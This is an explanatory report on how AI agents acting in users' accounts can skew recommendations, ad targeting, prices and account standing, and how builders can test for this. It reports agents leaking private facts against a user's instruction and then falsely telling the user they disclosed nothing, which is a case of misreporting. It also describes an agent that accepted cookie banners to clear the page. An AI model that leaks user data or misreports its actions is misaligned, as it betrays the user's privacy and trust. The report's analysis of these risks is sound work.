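An agent's choice also depends on the page layout. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock shop called ACES, in which an agent sees eight products in two rows of four and chooses one. In 500 scenarios for each of eight product categories, the researchers randomly changed the products' positions, labels, prices, ratings and review counts. Because the changes were random, any systematic effect on the agent's choice can be attributed to them.

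They estimated that if all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time. Moving that product to the middle of the top row would make Claude about five times as likely to choose it. GPT-4.1 tended to choose from the first column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from the third and fourth. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias persisted when the researchers replaced the page with a plain ranked list like one an API might supply.

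Labels also affected which products the agents chose. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised the chance to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" tag lowered it to between 7.9% and 8.9%. If the shop then treats the agent's choice as the user's taste, its data about the user will partly reflect its own labels.

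Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that people also favour top rows and badges. A shop can try to correct for these human habits because they are fairly stable across millions of customers. The agents' habits differed between models, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. A correction designed for people would therefore be wrong for most agents, and one designed for a particular agent could stop working when its model is updated.

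ACES probably overstates the problem for a user who gives clear instructions. The agents received a generic request with no personal preferences, so position and badges could influence their choices more. An instruction to prioritize price reduced the badge's influence, though some position bias remained. The mock shop also had no product pages to open, so the experiment measured only final choices, not the product views that lead to them.

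*AgenticShop* did give the AI systems personal information. Kim and colleagues built shopper descriptions from the histories of Amazon customers with at least 100 reviews. A language model then checked the chosen products against a list of each shopper's requirements, such as brand, price and style. Four of the eight systems were agents that operate live websites. Given an exact product title, the best of these, SeeAct, found the right brand and type of product 88% of the time, but its picks met only 37% of the shopper's requirements. When the four agents had to browse for things the shopper might like, their picks met between 14% and 21% of the requirements.

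Broken links account for part of this. Between 33% and 59% of the four agents' results led to invalid or irrelevant pages, which scored nothing. But the agents also chose products that didn't match what the shopper wanted. Around 70% of the failures on price came from products over the shopper's budget, and promotional content often distracted the agents. If the agents had been working inside the shoppers' accounts, the shop could have logged interest in many products that the shoppers would have rejected.

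Newer models have since surpassed those used in both experiments, and today's agents may well choose better. Better choices would improve the evidence from purchases, but the shop would still log views of every product the agent considered and rejected.

Errands for other people are another source of error. Neither experiment covers them, and nobody seems to have measured how often people send agents on them. An agent could add to the drift by opening more pages per errand and by making such errands so easy that people run more of them.

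### Do modern recommenders absorb the noise?

A sceptic could reply that recommenders have always had to deal with bad data. Families share accounts, children borrow phones, and people fall asleep while videos autoplay. Services must already cope with this to stay in business, so perhaps one more source of stray clicks makes no difference.

The best support for this view comes from real users. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) analysed donated TikTok histories containing 2.65 million videos and compared the videos shown before and after each of about 83,000 likes. The videos shown after a like resembled the liked video slightly less than those shown before it. This held for the next 10, 50 and 100 videos. If a like quickly pulled the feed towards its subject, the later videos should have resembled the liked one more closely.

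The feeds already changed a lot from day to day. Users spent about half of each day's viewing time on their five main topics, but on average four of those five were different the next day. Over six months, the typical user spent only about a fifth of their viewing time on their top five topics. In a feed that changes this quickly, the effect of an afternoon of toy content might disappear within days.

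This is good evidence against worrying about a single stray like, but weaker evidence about agents. People tend to like a video in the middle of a run of similar ones, so the feed would probably have shifted to other topics afterwards even if the like had some effect. The study has no comparison feed for the same person without the like. Its longest comparison, 100 videos, covers only about a third of a typical day's viewing. The study also looked at one action, while an agent produces dozens of related ones.

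One part of the audit by Pecher and colleagues comes closer to testing this effect. Some accounts watched 25 cooking videos and then 25 on a contested topic, and cooking soon dominated their feeds. After three days, the researchers had these accounts search for and watch another 25 videos on the contested topic, but the feeds barely changed. So a burst of about the size an agent might produce did little to displace an interest that the account kept reinforcing. But the contested topics included some that TikTok appears to limit, so a burst of holiday or toy videos might have changed the feeds more.

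Recommender researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *ANCHOR* (2026) starts from the premise that noise in implicit feedback distorts preference models, and it uses AI agents to generate artificial stray clicks so that a system can learn to filter them out. Outsiders can't easily tell whether commercial services already filter such clicks well.

Some of the evidence that recommenders can absorb agent activity also measures the effect on shared models, not on one person's profile. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) tested how agent activity affects a click model, which learns from clicks which items are relevant. When the least reliable group of agents supplied half of the training data, a standard measure of the model's accuracy fell by 8.5%, a modest loss for so much contamination. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) warns, however, that agents could degrade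 recommendations for human users. A shared model can learn from millions of other people, whereas an agent could easily supply half of the activity behind one person's profile.

Absorption also depends on the agent stopping. Suppose the user makes ten clicks a day and an agent opens ten apartment listings a day in the same account. Under the 2% rule, apartments soon settle at around half of the profile. A plain average over 1,000 earlier clicks changes more slowly, but apartments still reach 19% after 30 days and 33% after 100. A long history therefore protects against a single errand much better than against a standing task. This drift may improve the recommendations while the user is looking for a home, but it becomes pollution once they sign a lease, particularly if nobody switches the agent off.

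## Estimating the effect on ads, search results and prices

An agent's effect on recommendations mostly stays within the app where it worked, but its effect on ads can spread because many unrelated sites use the same advertising companies. If one of those companies can connect an agent's hotel search with the user's visit to a news site the next day, the user may see hotel ads there.

### How a hotel page can change the ads on a news site

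In the Lisbon example, the agent opened 24 hotel pages in the user's Chrome browser. Such pages usually load scripts from advertising and analytics companies. Suppose one of these companies also works with the news site she reads. Its script on the hotel pages reads the company's cookie in her browser and reports each page's address. The company then adds her to an interest segment, a labelled group of people that advertisers can pay to reach. *HARPO* (2021), which describes a tool for confusing such systems, gives "travel-europe" and "health-dementia" as examples of segments.

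When she opens the news site, it auctions the space beside the article while the page loads. A hotel chain could bid b = 1000 × p × v, where b is the price per thousand views, p is the chance that one view leads to a booking, and v is the chain's profit on a booking. With a profit of €20 and a chance of 1 in 100,000, it would bid €0.20. If it raises its estimate of p to 5 in 100,000 because of the segment, it bids €1.00 and will probably beat advertisers who know nothing about her.

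These figures are invented. As with the apartment search, the drift becomes pollution once she has booked, and the ads are then a nuisance for as long as she stays in the segment.

Agents may also expose their users to more tracking companies than a scripted browser would. *Beyond the Landing Page* (Sakib, Akram and colleagues, 2026) sent two agents to 2,000 popular sites and had a scripted browser revisit the same addresses. An agent using the Browser Use framework encountered 6.0 tracking organizations per page, compared with 4.0 for the script. An agent that worked from screenshots encountered 7.2, compared with 4.3.

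Cookie banners explain part of this. Pages with consent-management software made up 28% of the total but accounted for more than 60% of the additional trackers. In a separate run on 445 sites, the Browser Use agent explicitly accepted cookies 201 times and rejected them once. It had instructions to dismiss anything that blocked the page, and accepting cookies closes the banner. In the ten seconds after a confirmed consent click, pages loaded scripts from an average of 9.2 new outside domains, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click.

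The comparison with people is less clear. Sakib and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to browse some of the sites. On pages both visited, the Browser Use agent encountered 1.7 times as many tracking organizations as the volunteers, but it also stayed about four times as long. When the researchers cut its records to match the volunteers' viewing times, the difference disappeared, though the screenshot agent still encountered 28% more. Both agents ran on the same small open model, without logins and mostly from one US location, where cookie banners are less common than in Europe. The researchers counted trackers but did not measure the segments or ads that followed.

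### Where the chain breaks

An advertising company has to match the two visits before it can show hotel ads on the news site. Cookies can't link visits made in different browsers, since even Firefox and Safari on the same computer store their cookies separately (*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, 2025). Ads based on a cloud browser's cookies should therefore not appear on the user's laptop.

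According to *Private Again* (2026), a legal paper on agents and anonymity, companies can also track people by IP address or by device fingerprint, which combines details such as installed fonts and screen resolution. A cloud machine normally has a different IP address and fingerprint from the user's laptop, but signing in can still link the two through the user's account.

The table applies this reasoning to the Lisbon search. The entries are inferences from how identifiers work, not test results for particular products.

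| Where the agent works | Link through cookies on her laptop | Link through her travel account | Hotel ads on other sites she reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own browser, signed in | Yes, unless the browser blocks it | Yes | Likely |
| A separate logged-out session on her laptop | No, but the IP address may match | No | Possible |
| A cloud browser, signed in | No | Yes | Possible, if companies match accounts across devices |
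| A cloud browser, logged out | No | No | Unlikely |

Before the agent opens any hotel page, its maker might also start a record that advertisers can use. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) audited ten popular AI browser assistants and found that three sent identifiers to Google's analytics service. One of the three, Merlin, also sent the text of users' prompts.

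AI companies are also joining the advertising system. According to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), OpenAI states that it doesn't give advertisers in ChatGPT the content of conversations or memories. But advertisers can install an OpenAI script on their own sites to report page views and purchases to OpenAI. A builder who checks only the travel site's trackers could miss this.

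### What advertisers' bids show

Most advertising profiles are hidden from outsiders, but researchers can sometimes see how much advertisers bid to show a user an ad. Many sites run part of this auction in the visitor's browser, where a researcher can record each advertiser's bid. If two accounts get different bids for the same ad space at the same time, advertisers probably have different information about them.

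*Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues, 2022) used this method to test whether automated activity changes the ads an account receives. The researchers set up ten Amazon accounts, each with its own Echo speaker. For nine of them, a computer installed up to 50 voice apps on one theme, such as fashion or pets, and spoke commands to them. The tenth account was a control. The researchers then visited popular websites in browsers signed in to each account and compared advertisers' bids.

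Installing the apps made no clear difference to bids. After the computer had used them, six of the nine accounts received significantly higher bids than the control. The median bid for the pets account was 0.156 per thousand views, about five times the control's 0.030. The study's best-known figure, bids up to 30 times the control's average, comes from the health and fitness account, whose bids were not significantly higher overall. The fashion account is a better example because its bids reached 27 times that average and were significantly higher overall.

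The speaker was separate from the browser, so the browser's cookies could not have recorded the voice commands. The Amazon account connected the two. Similarly, an agent working in a cloud browser could affect the ads on a user's laptop if it signs in to the user's account with a company that also sells advertising. Another 41 companies matched their identifiers with Amazon's, and these partners generally bid more than other advertisers.

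Iqbal and colleagues also requested the data that Amazon held on each of the nine accounts. Amazon listed advertising interests for only three, and some were odd. It listed electronics and DIY tools for the health and fitness account, and later pet supplies for the smart home account. If the accounts had belonged to real people interested in fitness and smart homes, these entries might have been pollution.

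The experiment is several years old, and an errand involves much less activity than using 50 voice apps. But it shows that commands spoken by a computer could change the bids on an account. Nobody seems to have published a similar test with a browsing agent.

Some privacy tools create this kind of drift on purpose. AdNauseam, a browser extension, clicks on ads in the background, while HARPO visits extra pages to mislead trackers. HARPO measures the change in two ways that would also work for an agent. One is the share of segments in the new profile that were not in the original, and the other is the total number of segments added or removed. Suppose a user's segments are running, cookery and software before an errand, and running, cookery, European travel and luxury hotels afterwards. Half of the segments in the new profile were not in the original, and three segments have been added or removed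 in total. HARPO is designed to make both numbers high, whereas the builder of an agent would usually want them near zero.

### When agents click on ads

AI agents click on ads, and a click is a stronger sign of interest than a page view. Stöckl and Nitu (2025), in *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, gave four agents ten holiday-booking tasks on a mock hotel site and ran each task ten times. In 100 runs per agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o each clicked the banner ad 59 times, OpenAI's Operator 47 times and Gemini 2.0 Flash 29 times.

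The banner advertised a romantic hotel in Paris, and most of the requests were for something romantic, so the hotel was often a reasonable answer. When the request was for something cheap, the agents nearly always chose the cheapest hotel, which wasn't advertised. The ad's format also mattered. After Stöckl and Nitu replaced the banner's text with an image, GPT-4o clicked the banner only 18 times, but its clicks on a sponsored listing rose from 12 to 44.

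A later experiment, *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025), had a very different result for banners. It used a copy of an Austrian newspaper's site and recorded 120 runs of subscription and competition tasks with the same three models, leaving out Operator. The agents never clicked the banners at the sides of the page, which had no separate button in the page's code. In 79 runs they used an "Order Now" strip at the bottom, which led directly to what the task required. Builders can't apply the click rates from these experiments elsewhere, especially to newer models, but the results suggest checking whether an agent clicks ads as part of its normal route to the goal.

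Ad companies already have a category for such clicks. Google's *Invalid clicks* includes clicks from automated tools among those that don't represent genuine interest. Google removes the invalid clicks it detects from advertisers' bills and campaign statistics. The trade publication PPC Land describes two tiers of invalid traffic. Companies can catch general invalid traffic, such as known crawlers and visits from certain data centres, with lists and routine checks. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes more analysis to find. Azad and Waters (2026) explain in *Seeing Beyond the Headlines* that their company, the bot-detection firm HUMAN, puts agents that identify themselves in the general tier and those that don't in the sophisticated one.

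It is less clear how to count an agent that acts for a real customer. The Media Rating Council, which sets standards for measuring audiences, lists this question among the industry's "grey areas" in *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026). The council plans to release new rules in phases until early 2027. It also avoids equating invalid traffic with fraud because, as it has noted elsewhere, much of this traffic involves no intent to deceive.

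These filters protect advertisers from paying for worthless clicks, but they may do little for the user. Google's definition covers billing and statistics, so a click could disappear from a hotel's bill while the user stays in the travel segment. The filters also miss many bots. Adalytics, an advertising technology company, found that a tool from the verification firm IAS labelled undeclared bots as human in 77% of the page views it sampled. An agent in the user's own browser exposes her profile most, and it should also be especially hard to catch, since its traffic comes from a home connection and carries her usual cookies.

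### What an observer could infer from an agent's behaviour

An agent can also expose facts about its user by choosing one option over another. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on pairs of made-up websites. In one task, the agent reads the user's occupation in a staff directory, then looks for resources on a second site, which has a general collection and separate ones for clinicians, developers and educators. The user has told the agent not to give personal details to any website, and the general collection is good enough for the task. If the agent opens the clinicians' collection, the second site's owner can guess the user's job from the access log.

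Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, ran 100 such tasks in 9,760 sessions. When the agent had read the private fact, it chose the matching option 61.1% of the time. To allow for choices an agent would make anyway, Shahriar and colleagues also sent agents straight to the second site and subtracted how often they picked the same option. The average increase was 53 to 66 percentage points, depending on the model.

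The increase was largest, averaging 83 points, for facts such as occupation, subscription level and document ownership. It was under 3 points for the identity of the user's bank or health provider, which the agents mostly protected. An agent was also more likely to disclose a fact if it had needed it for the earlier task. The agent's own account isn't reliable evidence for a tester, because in 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing personal.

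To estimate roughly how much the site's owner could learn from a click, suppose there are four equally common occupations, each with its own collection. Before the click, the chance that a user is a clinician is 25%. Agents that had read a fact chose the matching option 61.1% of the time and any particular wrong option 1.2% of the time. If every visiting agent knew its user's occupation, a click on the clinicians' collection would raise that chance to 94% (0.611 / (0.611 + 3 × 0.012)). If one agent in ten knew, the click would raise it only to about 50%, because uninformed agents sometimes choose a specialist collection too.

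The inference in these tests was correct, so they show disclosure of a private fact rather than pollution. Real sites rarely offer options that match a private fact so closely.

Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied an observer, such as an internet provider, that can see which domains an agent contacts but not the pages. Research agents are fairly easy to follow from domains alone because they visit 70 to 140 per question. The researchers had an agent answer a week of questions for invented people, each with 32 recorded traits. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the lists of domains and asked it to infer the traits.

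For most of the invented people, 12 to 14 of the 32 inferences scored above 0.7 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, and the highest count was 19. The model scored 0.98 on health insurance and 0.90 on veteran status, but guessing "insured" and "not a veteran" for every American adult would usually be right without any traffic data. The researchers had also written the questions around five of each person's traits, which made those traits easier to infer.

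An advertising company, by contrast, sees only the pages that carry its scripts, but it can see their full addresses, which helped the model reconstruct users' questions better than domains alone did. Jeong and colleagues removed known advertising and analytics domains from the traffic as noise. Both studies show that an observer could make these inferences, but not that advertisers make them.

Jeong and colleagues also provide a newer test of deliberate confusion. When the agent ran one decoy question alongside each real one, the similarity in purpose between the reconstructed and original questions fell from 0.77 to 0.61. Decoys designed to suggest a different kind of person reduced the median score for job-related traits from 0.90 to 0.68 but had no effect on behavioural traits. An agent's stray browsing could therefore pollute a user's profile without protecting their privacy, because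 much of the true information could remain.

### How far search results depend on history

An agent's errand may have little effect on ordinary search results. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a study of how to audit AI agents, reports that audits in 2013 and 2018 found relatively limited personalization. The forged searches described earlier did move many Google results in 2013, but the attackers had picked keywords for that purpose. These findings are too old to show how much Google or Bing now uses a signed-in person's history, so a builder who needs to know will have to test it.

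AI-written answers may be more sensitive to information about the user than traditional search results are. In a case study, *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* reports that AI agents cited different sources depending on what they knew about the user's preferences or political party. It concludes that in this respect the agents resemble personalized social media more than traditional search engines. Vekaria and colleagues found that four of the ten browser assistants they audited, including Copilot, could use a person's location, age, gender, wealth and interests to personalize their answers to searches.

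Neither study tested whether an agent's earlier clicks change later answers. A mistake in the assistant's memory, such as the supposed holiday in Portugal described earlier, is a more direct risk. When the user next asks about restaurants, the assistant could suggest places in Lisbon even if the hotel visits had no effect on the underlying search results. A test should therefore check the AI answer separately from the list of links.

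### Whether an errand could raise the user's prices

Suppose the user returns to the travel site a day after the agent's search and finds that a room costs €15 more. The increase alone doesn't show that the site raised the price because it saw her interest, since hotels also change prices as rooms sell, and the site may have switched her to a different rate or currency. To show personalized pricing, she would need evidence that another customer could get the same room on the same terms at the same time for less.

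Other effects can look similar. A site that infers a large budget could list expensive hotels first without changing any price, which is called steering. It could also offer a discount to some customers but not to her. Steering needs only the ranking that sites already do, so it is the easiest of these effects for an agent to cause by accident. Higher ad bids raise what an advertiser pays to reach her, not what she pays for a room.

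Shahriar and colleagues cite research from 2012 to 2014 on price discrimination in online shops as evidence that personal information has commercial value. This makes it reasonable to suspect that agents' browsing raises prices, but doesn't establish that it does so today. A builder should treat a personal price increase as a possibility to test and not include a figure for it in an estimate.

An agent could also make personalized pricing harder. *Private Again* argues that agents can restore buyers' anonymity, much as people already do with private browsing, virtual payment cards, parcel lockers and temporary email addresses. A seller that can't recognize a buyer has no profile to base a price on. The drawback, according to the paper's subtitle, is that anonymity also removes the proof of discrimination.

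A simple way to check whether the agent's visit raised a price is to look up the same hotel room and dates within the same minute, once from the user's account and once from a clean browser in the same country. The comparison should be repeated several times, alternating which search goes first, and should use totals that include taxes and exclude member discounts. If the account's price is higher only once, the cause is more likely a room selling out between the two searches than the agent's visit.

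## Checking the effect on account standing

Account standing is the trust or risk score a service uses to decide whether to accept a login, ask for a code, hold a payment or close the account. Poor standing can lock the user out of an app, whereas a polluted profile makes the app less useful. Services rarely show the score, so a tester has to look for its effects.

### How a session becomes a risk score

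Services keep their scoring formulas secret, partly so that fraudsters can't study them. A typical system combines signals that are more common in fraud or automation than in ordinary use, such as an unfamiliar device, failed passwords, very fast requests and an odd sequence of actions.

Suppose the travel site in the Lisbon example adds up risk points and requires extra verification at 40. The user signs in through a cloud browser, which the site treats as a new device (20 points), and mistypes her password twice (10 points). The agent then opens 24 hotel pages at an unusually steady pace (15 points). The total is 45, so the site asks for a code. All three signals have the same innocent cause, a user trying out an agent, but the site counts them as separate warnings. Real systems usually learn their weights from past fraud cases, but they can make the same mistake.

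If the points halve every 30 days, she still has 22.5 a month later. She then signs in on a new phone, which adds 20 points and brings her to 42.5. The site requires a code again, although the new phone alone would not have triggered the check. A score can also outlast the session because the service has put a lasting label on the account or device, or because a restriction stays until someone reviews an appeal.

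Some restrictions end quickly. Tuya, which runs a platform for smart-home devices, restricts an account for one hour if it calls the same interface repeatedly within milliseconds (*"Account behavior is abnormal, restricted use." How to remove the restriction?*, 2025). An agent that takes several seconds between clicks is unlikely to reach that rate, but one that sends requests through an API could.

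A phone setting that banks treat as a warning sign can also stay on after an agent finishes its task. Many phone agents use accessibility permission, which lets software read the screen and tap on behalf of people with disabilities. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes a Chinese study of six phones with agents, some of which left this permission on after the agent had hailed a ride. Banks check for it because malware uses it too. For example, a Standard Chartered instruction sheet shows owners of Honor phones how to turn it off for apps "with potential risks". A user could therefore have trouble with a banking app that the agent never opened.

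### The Doubao phone in December 2025

The best-documented case of an agent affecting account standing involves the Nubia M153, a phone that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, developed with the manufacturer ZTE. It went on sale to developers and industry professionals on 1 December 2025. ByteDance's Doubao assistant, built into the phone, could read the screen and simulate taps in other companies' apps. Lv, Li and Zheng report in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* that it did so with a permission that phone makers normally reserve for their own system software.

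On 3 December, users reported that WeChat, China's main app for messages and everyday payments, had logged them out after the assistant tried to operate it. The stated reason was an abnormal login environment. WeChat said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered its existing risk controls. Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank displayed warnings in their apps, asking users to disable the assistant before continuing. According to Sacks, the banks could not tell the agent's actions from the user's.

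Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and its payments affiliate Alipay also restricted the phone. Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) reports that Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Idle Fish and the ticket seller Damai refused logins even when people opened the apps by hand. But Tech Edition's *ByteDance faces growing resistance as Chinese apps block its AI-driven smartphone* (2025) reports that Chen Tang, an early buyer, could still log in manually, and that apps limited or flagged his accounts once the assistant tried to control the apps. Some apps may therefore have responded to the phone itself and others to what the agent did on it.

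ByteDance removed its Doubao assistant's ability to operate WeChat. TMTPost's *AI Assistant "Doubao" to Tighten Rules on Automated Smartphone Operations* (2025) reports that on 5 December the company announced limits on using the assistant to collect rewards meant for human users, on using it in financial apps, and on some uses in games.

It isn't clear how far security explains the restrictions. A cybersecurity specialist quoted in Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) attributes the warnings and logouts to the way the assistant imitated human taps. Defenders of the phone argued instead that rival companies were protecting their traffic and data. Both could be true, and the user loses access either way.

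Reports give little detail on how long the restrictions lasted. A First Financial News report, relayed by the investor site Webull, describes users who logged back into WeChat but still had the problem. Tech Edition mentions locked accounts and temporary suspensions without giving their length. *豆包手机助手与《王者荣耀》风控冲突* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that accounts gradually regained access after ByteDance withdrew the WeChat function. None of these reports gives the number of accounts affected or the date the last one recovered.

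A long WeChat restriction could also affect the user's money. CnTechPost's *What should you do if WeChat login is restricted?* (2020) reports that Tencent, WeChat's owner, let users with a "permanently restricted" login withdraw their balance, redeem investments and repay loans through a separate screen. The procedure may have changed since, and there is no sign that any Doubao user was permanently restricted.

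### Bans with the agent switched off

The second Doubao phone, the NaviX Ultra, went on sale to the public on 16 September 2026. On the evening of 24 September, owners reported that Tencent's game Honor of Kings was logging them out with a warning about the device environment. Some received a one-minute ban for using "third-party auxiliary tools". The Doubao team apologized the next day, said the assistant had not operated the game, and advised owners to stop logging in repeatedly and to appeal through the game's support.

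A Chinese reporter then played the game by hand with the phone-control function turned off and soon got the same ban notice. Huxiu infers that the game's anti-cheating system reacted to the phone's ability to simulate taps, which remains even when the assistant is idle. That would explain how ByteDance could deny any automated play while people close to Tencent denied any change in its rules. But one reporter's test can't confirm the technical cause, and neither company has published it.

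This complicates the choice of baseline. If a tester compares the agent's session with the user doing the task by hand on the same phone, both may trigger a ban, and the agent will seem to have no effect. Comparing the agent phone with an ordinary one would show how the phone itself affects account standing.

ByteDance now lets app developers decide whether the assistant may operate their apps. It announced this protocol on 14 September, with a 30-day period during which the assistant would not operate any app whose developer hadn't agreed. The Honor of Kings bans came ten days into that period, so a promise not to operate an app doesn't necessarily protect the user's account standing.

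By mid-October, 151 apps, including WeChat, Taobao, Alipay and Honor of Kings, had refused to let the Doubao phone's assistant carry out tasks in them, according to Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone*. Tencent's companies account for 65 of them and Alibaba's for 23. The assistant can still open these apps, but the user has to carry out the task. Apps that haven't refused may become available gradually, and their developers can opt out later. ByteDance updates the list every Wednesday, so a copy from last month may be out of date.

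Tencent allows some phone agents. DoNews' *二代豆包手机，还没解决旧问题* (2026), an article on the second Doubao phone, reports that WeChat opened a direct channel for agents to Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo in 2026, but not to Nubia or Doubao. The same task could therefore put an account at more risk on one phone than on another.

### Google accounts and OpenClaw

Outside China, the best-known restrictions came from Google. In February 2026 it suspended many users' access to Antigravity, its AI platform for developers, because they had connected it to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* explains that the connection let OpenClaw use Google's Gemini models at a subsidized price, which strained the service. Google objected to how the agent obtained its model, so the case offers little evidence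 about agents that shop or browse in a user's account.

The dispute over how far the bans reached is more relevant. Google's Varun Mohan said only Antigravity access had been cut and services such as Gmail and Photos still worked. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that other users disagreed, and that one posted an email from Google saying it had disabled his whole account. The email cited a policy violation but didn't mention OpenClaw. The blogger DeepakNess relays a claim that another person lost an entire Google account after linking Gmail to OpenClaw, without using Antigravity's models. That case would be closer to an ordinary agent task, but the claim rests on one person's post.

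On 27 February, Google announced that it was restoring access for everyone whose Antigravity account it had recently restricted for using third-party tools, though its terms still prohibited such tools. Other restrictions may have lasted longer. In *WORD OF CAUTION*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of Google's cloud service describes a full account freeze on 31 March, within 12 hours of testing OpenClaw through the Gemini API. The account was still closed when the user posted, and the freeze had also cut off access to backups stored there.

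These users had agreed to terms that made them responsible for the tools they connected. The forum thread *Account Restricted Without WARNING* quotes Antigravity's ban on "using the Service in connection with products not provided by us". Another user, in *Explanation regarding the suspension of my account*, did not know about the rule and complained that OpenClaw gave no warning.

The user is also responsible for the agent's actions because they delegated them. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents and platform access, describes an agent as a proxy that acts for the account holder and within the holder's permission. The agent has no account standing of its own, so any loss of standing falls on the user. Whether a service may forbid such agents is disputed, notably in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over its shopping agent, but a user can lose an account long before a court decides.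 A builder should therefore read each service's rules on automation and warn the user before connecting an account.

### Ratings, returns and credit inquiries

Some records affect how other people treat the user. Hosts review guests, drivers rate passengers, shops track returns, and lenders see credit applications. There seems to be no published case of an agent damaging a user's rating or credit record, so the examples here are plausible risks inferred from how these systems work.

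*Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) gives ByteDance's example of a user saying "Book me a car to the office", and the assistant confirming the address, picking a type of car and placing the order. If the assistant sends the driver to the wrong entrance, the driver may give the passenger one star. That would lower the average of a passenger with 50 ratings from 4.9 to about 4.8, but the average of someone with five perfect ratings would fall to about 4.3, which the next driver is more likely to notice.

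Returns can build up in a similar way. Suppose a customer has returned one of the last 20 items she ordered, and an agent orders a jacket in three sizes for her to try on. If she sends two back, she has returned three of 23 items, which raises her return rate from 5% to 13%. Some retailers restrict customers who return a lot. Mistaken purchases like those Zhang and colleagues describe can also lead to returns. Similarly, an agent that reserves three hotels and cancels two adds cancellations to the customer's record with the hotels or booking site.

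Loan comparisons need particular care because they can add inquiries to the user's credit report. In the United States, a request for an estimated rate usually causes a soft inquiry, which other lenders can't see. A full application usually causes a hard inquiry, which they can see for up to two years. An agent looking for the cheapest personal loan might submit five full applications because the exact rates appear only at the end. If the user would have applied to two lenders by hand, the agent has added three hard inquiries. Credit-scoring formulas often count several mortgage or car-loan inquiries within a few weeks as one, but many don't do this for personal loans.

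Users generally can't delete an honest review of them or a credit inquiry they authorized. But the actions that create these records are easier to control than page views, because an agent has to submit something. A builder can require approval before every booking, cancellation, return and credit application. The approval prompt should state the possible consequence, such as a hard credit check by the lender, instead of just "Submit application?"

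### A check before and after the task

A tester should first try the task on a spare account if the service allows one. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone screens, used controlled devices and test accounts, and it warns that incorrect actions can cause unintended changes in an app. A new account can reveal an obvious block, but it has no long record of good behaviour, so the service may treat it differently from the user's own.

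For the user's account, the check compares what is visible before and after the task.

| What to record | Before the task | After the task |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Existing notices in the app and in email | New notices, with their wording and time |
| Extra verification | How often recent logins required a code or puzzle | Whether later logins require one more often |
| Features | Whether payments, messages, bookings and offers work | Anything missing or refused |
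| Limits | Spending, transfer and credit limits shown in the app | Any reduction |
| Reputation | Ratings, returns, cancellations and credit inquiries | New entries and changed totals |

The user should make both checks by hand, from the same device and network. Repeating the second check the next day, after a week and after a month would help catch reviews and restrictions, which can arrive late. Checking more often could itself cause trouble, because the service scores each login too.

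A single request for a login code after an agent session is weak evidence that the session affected the account's standing. If a service normally requires a code at one login in ten, a request will follow about one agent session in ten by coincidence. Three requests in a row would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if logins were independent, but a service that has requested one code may keep requesting them for reasons unrelated to the agent.

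The score can change even when the check comes back clean. In the points example, an account with 39 points looks the same as an account with none until the next unusual login.

If a warning or verification request appears during the task, the agent should stop and hand over to the user. Lv and colleagues report that under Chinese industry guidelines published the day the first Doubao phone launched, agents must not bypass an app's verification by simulating the user. Retrying could also add failed attempts to the record. The tester should save the message, note which device and account were active, and use the service's official appeal process. Before testing on an account that matters, the user should keep copies of important files elsewhere, since a frozen account may hold the only backup.

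## Measuring the change with matched accounts

If a user's home page fills with toys after an agent's errand, the cause could be the agent, the December holidays, a change in the shop's ranking formula, or the user's own click on a toy. To separate these explanations, a tester needs a second account with the same history, used over the same weeks without the agent. The difference between the two accounts is an estimate of the drift the agent caused.

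Nobody seems to have published this test for a delegated agent, meaning one that does a task in its user's own account. The closest studies used accounts with invented tastes or measured something else. *Behind the Prompt* and *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* both use data from social platforms built for agents. A tester can still borrow most of the method from researchers who audit recommenders with accounts they control.

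### The procedure in order

1. Build the accounts in pairs. Both accounts in a pair need the same location, settings and declared age, and the same history of searches, views and purchases. Hosseinmardi and colleagues did this on YouTube with signed-in Google accounts. Four accounts replayed the same 60 videos from a real person's history, with viewing times and pauses in proportion to that person's, before going separate ways.

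2. Record what the service shows each account. Open the same pages from both accounts at the same time, and save the lists before clicking anything. *CoSimRec* (2026), a simulation of how coordinated content spreads through recommenders, also treats the lists shown before any user action as its stronger evidence, because later results depend on assumptions about how people click.

3. Toss a coin to decide which account in each pair gets the agent. Run the errand there, and have a person do the same errand by hand in the other account at about the same time.

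4. Record the same pages again, immediately and on the next day.

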